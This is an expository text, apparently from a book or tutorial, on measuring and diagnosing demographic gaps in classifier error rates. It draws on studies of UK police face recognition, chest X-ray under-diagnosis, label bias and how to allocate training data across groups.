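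Shrinking a sample also makes real differences harder to detect, which could have explained the result equally well. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a million cases whose true probabilities they knew. Expected calibration error rose as the test set shrank, even when the scores were perfectly calibrated, while measures based on the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) hardly changed. The effect faded when they made the scores badly miscalibrated. The simulation shows that the bias is real, but not that the skin cancer model was equally well calibrated for everybody. Only 1,494 images had a recorded skin tone, which implies about 70 images of dark skin in the whole dataset, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

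### Differences, ratios and sample sizes

A 5-point gap between true positive rates (TPRs) of 80% and 75% means positives in the second group are missed a quarter more often than in the first. With TPRs of 99% and 94%, they are missed six times as often. The difference in rates is the same in both cases. The ratio of the miss rates distinguishes them, but it can make a trivial gap look large when both miss rates are close to zero.

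Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose measuring bias by the number of people a tester would need to detect it. The fewer the people, the greater the bias. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂ the number is

N = ½ [ (z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂) ]²,

where the two z values depend on the significance level and the chance of detection that the tester wants. With the 5% level and 80% chance used above, N is about 1,000 per group for a 5-point gap centred on a TPR of 80%, and about 180 for TPRs of 99% and 94%.

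The choice of measure can reverse how systems rank by bias. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared published true positive rates for five face recognition systems. On Asian faces, one system recognised 65% of women and 80% of men, which was the largest difference of the five but the smallest ratio of error rates. Another recognised 90% of women and 97% of men, which was the smallest difference but the second-largest ratio. By the sample-size measure, the second system was the least biased (N = 214) and the first was the second least biased (N = 154).

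N is roughly how much use a system gets before its bias becomes detectable, which makes it easy to understand. But its calculation treats the error rates as exact. Another system in the comparison had TPRs of 96.00% and 96.11% for Indian women and men, which gives an N of 536,364, and doubling that difference would cut N to about a quarter. N also doesn't measure harm. Five extra refusals per 100 good payers harm those five people just as much whether the group's TPR is 94% or 75%. For equality of opportunity, a tester should report both groups' rates and their difference with an interval, and can add N when ranking systems with very low error rates.

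### Whether another training sample would give the same gap

The intervals so far concern one finished classifier, so they leave out estimation variance, the differences between classifiers that the same method would build from different samples. When the lender fitted B's threshold to ten records, B's TPR was 75% or 91% at thresholds one standard deviation from the best one. A test with 1,000 of B's repayers would measure the TPR of the lender's classifier to within about 2 points, but a classifier built from another sample could easily have a TPR 8 points higher or lower.

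Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this variation by bootstrapping. They resampled the training data with replacement 101 times, trained a model on each version and ran all of the models on the same test set. For each person in the test set they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If B₀ models predict negative and B₁ predict positive, with B models in all, it is

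1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

A self-consistency of 1 means that all the models agree, and 0.5 means that they are evenly split. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that nearly a fifth or more of the models disagreed with the majority. For almost a quarter of people, the models were close to evenly split. Yet the average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small. In the Adult income data, predictions were more stable overall but less stable for men than for women.

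Cooper and colleagues concluded that most standard fairness datasets come close to equal error rates once one takes this arbitrariness into account, even without any fairness method. This casts doubt on studies that trained a few models, found a gap and credited a remedy with closing it. The finding is less reassuring about deployed systems, because applicants are subject to one particular model and whatever gap it has. Their approach also lets a set of models abstain when their predictions differ too much. Somebody must still decide those cases, and if they come mostly from one group, error rates calculated on the remaining cases miss a difference in how the groups are treated.

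The test-sample interval is the relevant one for a lender with a finished classifier. To judge whether a remedy works, a developer should also retrain on 50 to 200 resampled versions of the training data, with and without the remedy, and compare the spread of the error-rate gaps. Resampling can't reveal that the data came from a skewed source, though, because every version is drawn from the same skewed data.

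### Face recognition in British policing

British police forces use face recognition to identify people in images from CCTV, phones and doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. A match counts as a positive, so a false positive can make the wrong person a suspect.

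The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among six combinations of sex and ethnicity. The FPR below is the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned somebody.

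| Person searched for | FPR at threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
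| All Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| All Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| All White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| All women | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| All men | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |

The combined rows don't show the worst result. At a threshold of 0.8, women's FPR exceeds men's by about 2 points, but Black women's exceeds Black men's by 9.5, and among Asian people the men's rate is higher. At 0.9 there are no false positives, but TPR differs between groups. The software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. At 0.8 it found about 99% of each group. The Home Office summary doesn't give the threshold the police used, but it reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. Based on the laboratory's results,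 that rate suggests a threshold of 0.8 or lower.

The 401 volunteers supplied 3,914 photographs for these searches, but searches using photographs of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. For Black women, the laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points, about twice what the same number of unrelated photographs would produce. The 95% interval for their FPR at 0.8 runs from about 5% to 15%, and the gap between Black women and Black men is between 4 and 15 points. That gap would remain statistically significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons. The TPR gap between White and Black people at 0.9 has a p-value of 0.033, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for pairwise comparisons among three ethnic groups. The laboratory judged such corrections unnecessary.

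One of the laboratory's criteria is more troubling because it counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. The FPR of zero for Black women at 0.9 comes from 60 people. If each person's photographs succeed or fail together, that result would be compatible with a true FPR of up to 5%.

The test sample also differs from the target population. Its photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, unlike many CCTV stills, and a search of 19 million photographs has many more chances to find a lookalike than a search of 180,000. The laboratory partly adjusted for the mix of people by reweighting its searches to match arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women then made up 9% of the people wrongly returned as the top match, and White men 29%. The laboratory observes that the mix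 of people the police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does. But Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests and White men for 69%, so Black women were still heavily over-represented among the false matches.

#### What the authorities did

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Briefly's excerpt from an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. In that investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the problem only in late November 2025 and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology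 report* (2025).

When the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it said that it had bought a new algorithm, due for operational testing early in 2026. The police reissued their guidance that a trained operator and an investigator must both check every match, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the tested version dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had since updated it several times. The replacement, from Idemia, found everyone it should have and produced no false positives in any group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, but these zero error rates also need confidence intervals.

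Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, says that the inspectorate's November 2026 report still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human checks protect the public from the bias. A week before the report, the Home Office had announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

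*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage includes both right and wrong matches, so it can't be used to calculate an FPR. To calculate one, the police would have to find out, for a random sample of searches, whether the person was in the database.

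The problem extends beyond one British system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests whether commercial algorithms can tell if two photographs show the same person. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in the September 2026 results. CaraComp also repeats a Federation of American Scientists figure that false positives with the best system in March 2025 were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't show how common the errors were in either.

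#### What the test leaves open about the cause

The laboratory describes its test photographs in detail but gives no information about the images Cognitec used for training. Its results therefore can't show whether a shortage of Black women in the training data caused their high false positive rate.

Black women had a higher FPR than Black men at 0.8 and a higher TPR at 0.9, which is what an upward shift in scores would produce, although the TPR difference narrowly missed significance. A shift alone doesn't explain the differences between Black and White people. Black people had a higher FPR at 0.8 but a lower TPR at 0.9, which suggests that the scores separate matches from non-matches less well for them. Too few training images of Black people could cause this, as could photographs that capture less detail in darker faces.

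## Finding out whether the sample caused the gap

A developer who has measured a gap needs to know its cause before choosing a remedy. More records help a group that had too few, but not a group whose repayers never enter the files. The National Physical Laboratory could only test the police software from outside. A developer who holds the training records can also change them, retrain the model and see whether the gap changes.

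### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues compare a trained classifier with two hypothetical ones. One is the Bayes-optimal classifier. The other is the majority vote of all the classifiers that the same method would build from different training samples of the same size. They prove that a group's expected error is then a sum:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes. Bias arises where the majority vote departs from the Bayes-optimal classifier, and variance where individual classifiers depart from the majority vote. "Bias" here means a shortcoming of the model, not unfairness or distorted data. The sum holds for the overall error rate, the FPR and the miss rate, which is 1 − TPR. The gap between two groups is therefore

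| (noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B) |.

Three problems from the running example show the terms at work. Group A's miss rate is 16% throughout, and the table gives group B's.

| Problem in group B | Best possible rule | Rule learned from unlimited records | Rule learned from the actual records | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few records (25 of each label, 50 features) | 16% | 16% | 24% | Variance |
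| One rule learned from A, with x lower by 1 in B | 16% | 50% | 50% | Bias |
| x predicts less well in B | 31% | 31% | 31% | Noise |

The steps between columns are easier to interpret than the theorem's terms. A classifier that departs from the best rule sometimes classifies a person correctly when the best rule does not, so the theorem's weights on noise and variance can be negative. Suppose x is higher by 1 in B instead of lower. The shared rule then misses only 2.3% of B's repayers, which the theorem breaks down into 13.6 points of bias and −11.3 points of noise. The noise weights also depend on the model, so changing the model can change the noise term.

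The right response depends on the source of the gap. If the source is variance, the developer can collect more records. If it is bias, the developer can try a more flexible model or one that can treat the groups differently. If it is noise, the developer needs more informative features, because without them the gap closes only if predictions get worse for somebody. Chen and colleagues argue that developers should therefore investigate the data before constraining a model to be fair, especially in medicine, where it is hard to justify making predictions worse for one group.

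The decomposition can't detect a gap caused by unrepresentative records, because it assumes the records represent the population accurately. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave the origin of the data and historical bias in labels outside their analysis. When three in four of B's repayers are missing from the lender's files, the lowest-error rule for those files misses 38% of B's repayers. An analyst working only from the files would attribute the whole excess to noise and look for new features, when the lender needed to find its missing repayers.

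### Learning curves by group

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the number of training records. Chen and colleagues draw one for each group and fit it with

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records and α, β and δ are constants fitted separately for each group. The first term shrinks as records accumulate. What remains is δ, which combines noise and any bias that more data won't remove.

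In the running example with 50 features, B's error falls from 24% with 25 records of each label to 21% with 50, 19% with 100 and 17% with 400. The error is approaching 16%, the same as A's, so the gap comes from sample size. If x instead predicts less well in B, the error levels off at 31%. To find out whether a plateau is due to noise or bias, the developer can change the type of model. A more flexible model can lower a plateau caused by bias, but no model can remove the error due to noise.

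Chen and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data, using a model that was not given gender. The model correctly identified 61% of high-earning men and 55% of high-earning women, and its FPRs were 11% for men and 3% for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the TPR gap by 40%. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited records gives gaps of about 4 points for TPR and 8 points for FPR. More data of the same kind would therefore reduce the TPR gap somewhat but not the FPR gap.

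Their estimates of noise were higher for men than for women, even though women had the lower TPR. Overall noise is therefore a poor guide to equality of opportunity, and a developer should plot the curve for the false negative rate. Chen and colleagues also looked for the subgroups with the largest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggested that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

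In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates, so a difference in base rates can't explain that gap. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". The 12% is uncertain, because the data included only 832 Hispanic patients and few of them can have had cancer. More training data did not reliably reduce error in this group, and the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

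The results for book reviews suggested the opposite. A model that predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews had an average squared error of 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. Only 18% of the reviews were for books by women. The fitted curves leveled off at almost equal errors, 0.0011 and 0.0013, which implies that more reviews would close the gap. But errors that small would mean almost perfect predictions, which is hard to believe, and the curves extend far beyond the data. Chen and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they held the number of reviews for male authors at 1,939 and added reviews for female authors. The error for women then fell well below the error for men.

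### Checks in order

The first check below takes the least effort and the last takes the most, but developers can't rule out label bias until they have done the last one.

**Compare the sample with outside figures.** The developer compares each group's share and base rate in the sample with outside figures for the target population. If the lender's files show that 20% of group B repaid and a reliable outside figure is 50%, the files contain a quarter as many repayers per defaulter as they should. The formula from the running example then predicts a threshold of 0.69 and a TPR of 62%, which accounts for the whole gap. With a real model, the developer can multiply the predicted odds of repayment for everyone in B by four, recount the decisions and see how much of the gap disappears.

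The outside figure must describe the same people and the same outcome. Repayment rates among all adults in a region may differ from those among applicants, and one-year default rates differ from five-year rates. Agreement between the figures also proves little when both come from the same process, such as two sets of arrest records. A mismatch in group shares is weaker evidence that the sample caused the gap than a mismatch in base rates, because the best rule for a group can be the same as for everyone else even if the group is rare in the sample.

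The developer can train the model repeatedly on different shares of the records, such as an eighth, a quarter, half and all of them, and test every version on the same held-back people. This is worth doing twice, once shrinking both groups together and once shrinking only group B. The second set of runs shows what B's own records contribute, as in the book-review experiment.

**Fitting a separate model for each group** will close the gap if one shared rule is causing it. For example, when x is lower by 1 in group B, B's own model raises its TPR from 50% to 84%. But each separate model has fewer records to learn from, and Chen and colleagues found in early trials that this raised the error for both groups. It is fairer to compare B's own model with a shared model trained on the same number of records. When neither does better, as Blattner and Nelson found with American credit files, less informative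 features are the more likely explanation.

**The developer can audit the labels by group.** They draw random records from each combination of group and recorded label, and assessors decide each case again without seeing the original label. With 200 records per combination, the developer can estimate a 10% error rate to within about 4 percentage points. If the lender had recorded one in five of B's repayers as defaulters, the audit would find that about 17% of B's recorded defaulters had repaid.

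Agreement between assessors is a weaker check, because they can agree and all be wrong, particularly if a disease looks different in some patients. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared how often radiologists disagreed about chest X-rays from different groups in CheXpert. Disagreement was low and fairly even across groups, and the biggest difference was between age groups. The paper concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps between groups.

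Ceccon and colleagues propose a statistical warning sign of label bias that needs no new labels. It averages two differences in how well the model ranks positives above negatives. The first compares ranking within each group, and the second compares ranking when the positives come from one group and the negatives from the other. When they deliberately mislabelled positives, the measure rose on nearly every dataset, though hardly at all on COMPAS. A high value doesn't prove label bias, because the less informative x in the running example would also raise the measure by lowering the AUROC in group B, even with every label correct.

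The table shows what the checks would find for each problem in the running example.

| Problem | B's base rate in the files | More records of the same kind | Separate model for B | Relabelled records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers missing from the files | Too low | Gap stays | Gap stays | Labels right |
| Repayers recorded as defaulters | Too low | Gap stays | Gap stays | Labels wrong in B |
| Few records from B | Right | Gap shrinks | Gap stays or grows | Labels right |
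| One rule, with x shifted in B | Right | Gap stays | Gap closes | Labels right |
| x predicts less well in B | Right | Gap stays | Gap stays | Labels right |
| Fewer of B's applicants would really repay | Right | Gap stays | Gap stays | Labels right |

The last two rows look the same, but the AUROC falls when x predicts less well and stays at 0.92 when only the base rate differs. Real data usually combine several of these problems, so it helps to ask how much of the gap each check can account for.

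### Removing people and changing their labels

Ceccon and colleagues introduced the problems into the training data themselves, so they did not have to guess at the cause. They used eight pairs of a dataset and a group attribute. In some runs they removed a random 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept everybody but changed 20%, 80% or 100% of that group's positive labels to negative. The positive label was always the one that brings an advantage, such as a good credit rating or medical attention. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each run ten times.

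The figures below are TPR gaps in percentage points, from logistic regression for the first six rows and image networks for the last two.

| Data and groups compared | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult income, married and unmarried | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
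| COMPAS reoffending, white and Black | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Violent crime by community, white and other | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, over 25 and younger | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of a group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. In Adult, mislabelling one in five high-earning women lowered women's TPR from 53% to 40%, and deleting every woman lowered it to 41%. Random forests, which are more flexible than logistic regression, produced a larger gap when trained without women, at 30 points between men and women. A model trained only on men may have learned that husbands tend to have high pay without learning anything similar about wives.

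Some of the stable gaps are weak evidence. Across the ten runs, the gap had a standard deviation of 13 points in the German credit data and 11 points in the crime data, so neither dataset could have shown a moderate effect. The unchanged gap in COMPAS under full relabelling is also misleading, because both groups were much worse off. The TPR fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants.

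The difference between COMPAS and Adult comes from how well the other features reveal the group. Ceccon and colleagues trained models to predict group membership and got an AUROC of 0.69 on COMPAS, 0.93 for gender in Adult and nearly 1.00 for sex in the X-rays. A model applies what it wrongly learned about women only to women if it can identify them, and to everyone if it can't.

They also concluded that it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training when 20% of positives are mislabelled. Doing so reduced the gap in six of the eight pairs, but the change was more than twice its standard deviation only for marital status, where the gap fell by 13 points. This is therefore a possibility to check rather than a rule.

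#### What random removal leaves untouched

Random removal deletes positives and negatives at the same rate. If a developer deletes 80% of the women in Adult at random, about 11% of those who remain are still high earners, so the deletion should not shift the model's threshold for women. Adult is also large enough that more than 1,500 women remain in the training data, which is plenty for a logistic regression.

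Deleting three in four high-earning women and nobody else would remove far fewer records yet lower women's base rate in the training data from 11% to 3%. This kind of loss lowered B's TPR by 22 points in the running example, but Ceccon and colleagues did not test it. They also did not test samples that miss a particular kind of person, such as women in managerial jobs. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a group's share of the training data usually matters little if its members are randomly selected and enough of them remain.

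### Sex imbalance in chest X-rays

The best-known experiment on this question seems to contradict that conclusion. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks to recognise 14 diseases in the NIH chest X-rays. They varied women's share of the training images from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps, kept the total at 48,568 images, and used the same number of cases of each disease for men and women. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured AUROC separately for each sex.

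Models trained on images of only one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Larrazabal and colleagues found the same tendency in CheXpert and with two other network designs. Models trained on a balanced set did about as well for each sex as models trained only on that sex.

Ceccon and colleagues used the same NIH images and also found that removing all the women from the training data widened the TPR gap, from 1 point to 6. The two studies differ on partial imbalance. When Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women, so that women made up about 15% of the training data, the gap rose only to 3 points, and the change wasn't statistically significant. The gap was 4 points when they removed just 20%, so chance variation between runs probably accounts for much of both figures.

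Several differences in method could explain why the earlier study detected more. AUROC uses the whole ranking and varies less than a TPR at one threshold, and Larrazabal and colleagues had twice as many runs, so even a small loss could be statistically significant. They also held the total number of images constant, so adding men meant removing women, whereas Ceccon and colleagues only removed women. Ceccon and colleagues also kept one image per patient, because previous work had found that this reduced bias.

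Later studies have mostly found weaker effects. Alloula and colleagues cite two, from 2023 and 2025, in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed level or fell as women's share of the training data rose. In their own experiments on chest X-rays, patients with medical devices visible in the image made up less than 20% of the initial training data, but giving them a larger share of the later training data did not improve results for them. However, every model had first learned from a random sample of the full dataset, so even a group with no images in the later stage had been present in the earlier one. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when a group is missing from the start.

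*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models performed best on the most common age and sex groups, and much worse on patients under 40 and over 65. Under-representation could explain this, but age also changes which diseases people have and how they look on an X-ray. The paper compared existing groups without changing their shares of the training data, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from a group's rarity and how much from the difficulty of its cases.

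### The dispute over under-diagnosis

The hardest case in the literature involves sampling, label errors and base rates at once. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on each of three public collections and on all three combined, which held 707,626 images. They studied the "no finding" label, where a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. They called the FPR for this label the under-diagnosis rate, and they used the same threshold for every patient.

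In MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital, the under-diagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. In groups where the models called more sick patients healthy, they also called fewer healthy patients sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random error would have raised both rates, so the models must be leaning towards "healthy" specifically for these groups. They suspected that the models were amplifying doctors' known tendency to miss disease in the same groups.

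Sampling complicates the comparison. The Boston data include race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care, which leaves out about 100,000 images. The NIH hospital admits people because its researchers are studying their disease. Its data showed a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. The result for patients over 80 was based on only 37 images labeled "no finding".

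Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the study couldn't identify the cause. They argued that young patients more often have clear X-rays, which raises the TPR and FPR together. CheXpert's "no finding" rates are 7% for White women over 40 and 21% for Black women under 40. With these base rates in the running example, the lowest-error thresholds give an FPR of 1.1% and a TPR of 38% for the first group, and an FPR of 4.8% and a TPR of 63% for the second. The model is more than four times as likely to call a sick patient healthy in the second group, even though every label is correct and the images are equally informative.

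They also argued that random splitting had given the test labels the same errors as the training labels. Suppose doctors had recorded a quarter of the sick patients in a group as healthy. Judged against those labels, a model that copied the doctors exactly would appear to under-diagnose nobody, while a perfect model would appear to call healthy people sick. Treating the measured gap as under-diagnosis therefore assumes that the test labels are right. But then the training labels, which come from the same source, would be right too, and the model would have had no mislabelling to learn from.

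The running example shows when this happens. Let x now measure how healthy an X-ray looks, and let half the patients in group A be healthy. Each row gives the rule with the lowest error, given what the records show about group B.

| Group B | Sick patients called healthy, in truth | Sick patients called healthy, by the records | Healthy patients called healthy, by the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as group A | 16% | 16% | 84% |
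| A random quarter of sick patients recorded as healthy | 26% | 26% | 78% |
| The healthiest-looking quarter of sick patients recorded as healthy | 25% | 0% | 93% |
| Two-thirds of patients really healthy, all labels right | 26% | 26% | 91% |

As Bernhardt and colleagues warned, the harm doesn't show up in the records at all when doctors miss the sick patients who look healthiest. Under-diagnosis does show up if doctors miss sick patients at random, so the argument doesn't hold for every kind of label error. Only the last row of the table reproduces the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found, with more sick patients called healthy and fewer healthy patients called sick. A shift in the scores would produce it too. They took this pattern as a sign of selective under-diagnosis, but an ordinary difference in base rates explains it at least as well. The table doesn't rule out label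 errors as the cause, because real ones needn't follow either of the two simple forms it covers.

The labels did contain errors. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and Bernhardt and colleagues cite a check against radiologists in which the software's "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 out of 1. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that nobody had tested this software separately for each group. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised the related problem of other differences between the patients being compared.

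Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist, that the original team accepted several of the criticisms, including those about base rates, biased training data and the labelling software. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be addressed before hospitals use such models. Their original paper had argued that equal under-diagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is less common in one group. That argument still holds, because a sick young woman who is wrongly given low priority is harmed whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for base rates by resampling, reweighting or changing thresholds, whereas systematic mislabelling may require experts to relabel the images.

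#### Newer evidence

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found the same pattern in a newer model, which had learned from images paired with text. In MIMIC, the model's under-diagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. In groups where it called more sick patients healthy, it again called fewer healthy patients sick. The gaps are therefore unlikely to be specific to the 2021 networks. This result doesn't help identify their cause, because the test used the same collection and its recorded labels.

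*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* came closer to separating the causes, because its resampled test sets, described earlier, gave evidence that the mix of patients contributed to the gap. Recorded rates of individual diseases also differ between groups. According to *From Detection to Mitigation*, 18.3% of Black patients in CheXpert had an enlarged heart on record, compared with 11.5% of White and 12.9% of Asian patients. Neither result shows that the labels are equally accurate for all groups.

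Jones and Glocker (2025) explain in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* why such data alone can't settle the question. A group can have more "no finding" labels because its members are healthier, are scanned earlier in their illness, or have disease that doctors miss. Different causal explanations can fit the same records equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data.

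Experiments can measure how much harm label errors would do if they existed. Jones and Glocker changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative in 11 combinations of a medical dataset and a group attribute, then tested on clean labels. Accuracy didn't fall significantly where a model could identify the group with an AUROC below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as its members became easier to identify. Models could identify sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and race and age with at least 0.92. So if doctors under-diagnose some groups, chest X-ray models could readily learn to do the same.

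The remedy may need fewer new labels than this suggests. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated mislabelling of breast density in mammograms, in a majority group that the model could easily recognise. The group's TPR was 52% when the validation set, the records used to tune a model before testing, had the same false labels as the training set. It was 90% when the validation set was clean but the training set still had false labels. The running example suggests why. Mislabelling repayers at random lowers everyone's score in group B but leaves their order unchanged, so a threshold chosen on a small set of correct labels restores the TPR to 84%. This wouldn't work if the errors were concentrated among certain kinds of people, because the model would learn the wrong order.

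For rare diseases, even a clean test set may hold too few cases to measure a group's miss rate reliably. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of uncommon findings in chest X-rays, recommends reporting the number of cases in each group, the uncertainty of the miss rates and how the developer chose the threshold. When a group has only a handful of cases, one or two patients can make it appear badly under-diagnosed or not under-diagnosed at all.

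## Collecting more data: how much, and from which group

When the checks trace a gap to a shortage of records, the developer still has to decide how many more to collect and from whom. A learning curve for one group doesn't settle this, because a shared model also learns from everyone else's records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore split the curve into two terms. They approximate a group's error as

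error = s·n_g^(−p) + t·n^(−q) + d,

where n_g is the number of training records from the group, n is the number from all groups together, and the other letters are constants that the developer estimates. The first term covers what only the group's own records can teach the model, such as a threshold that suits the group. The second covers what anybody's records can teach it. The constant d is the floor that more data of the same kind can't lower.

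Suppose s = t = 1, p = q = 0.5 and d = 0.05 in both groups, and the developer can collect 10,000 records. If 500 of them come from group B, B's error is 0.045 + 0.010 + 0.050, or about 0.105. Replacing 1,500 of A's records with B's gives B 2,000 records and cuts its error to 0.082. A drops from 9,500 records to 8,000, but its error rises by only about 0.001.

The lender with 50 features faces the same trade-off. With 1,000 records of each label from A and 25 of each from B, B's average TPR was 76%. If the lender had collected 100 records of each label from B instead of from A, B's TPR would have been 82%, and A's would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

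### Why a minority should get more than its share

Under this law, a sample that mirrors the population is usually not the best choice, even for a developer who cares only about the average error. The table continues the example with 10,000 records and a population that is 5% B.

| Records from B | Error in A | Error in B | Error in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 0.0703 | 0.1047 | 0.0720 |
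| 1,231 (12%) | 0.0707 | 0.0885 | 0.0716 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 0.0712 | 0.0824 | 0.0717 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 0.0741 | 0.0741 | 0.0741 |

The reason is diminishing returns. When B has 500 records and A has 9,500, one more record from B lowers B's error 83 times as much as one more from A lowers A's. Group A has 19 times as many people, so the record from B still does over four times as much for the population's average. Moving records to B pays until the two effects are equal. Rolf and colleagues prove that this happens when group g's share of the sample is

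α_g = (γ_g s_g)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_h (γ_h s_h)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ_g is the group's share of the population and the sum runs over all groups. If s is the same everywhere, any group that is no larger than average gets at least its population share. If B's s were less than about 0.23 times A's, B would get less than its 5%, because its own records would matter too little.

The reduction in average error is tiny. More importantly, the average hardly changes over a wide range of shares for B. B could make up a quarter of the sample before the average error exceeded that of a proportional sample, and B's own error would by then have fallen to 0.080. Price differences can reverse this advice, though. If a record from B costs four times as much as one from A, the share for B that minimises average error on a given budget drops back to about 5%, ignoring the small term in n.

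### The law on real data

Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of two groups from one extreme to the other in five datasets, keeping the total fixed within each.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 photographs | Travels by air or by land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
| ISIC skin lesions | Malignant or benign | Patients 55 and over, younger patients | 4,092 |
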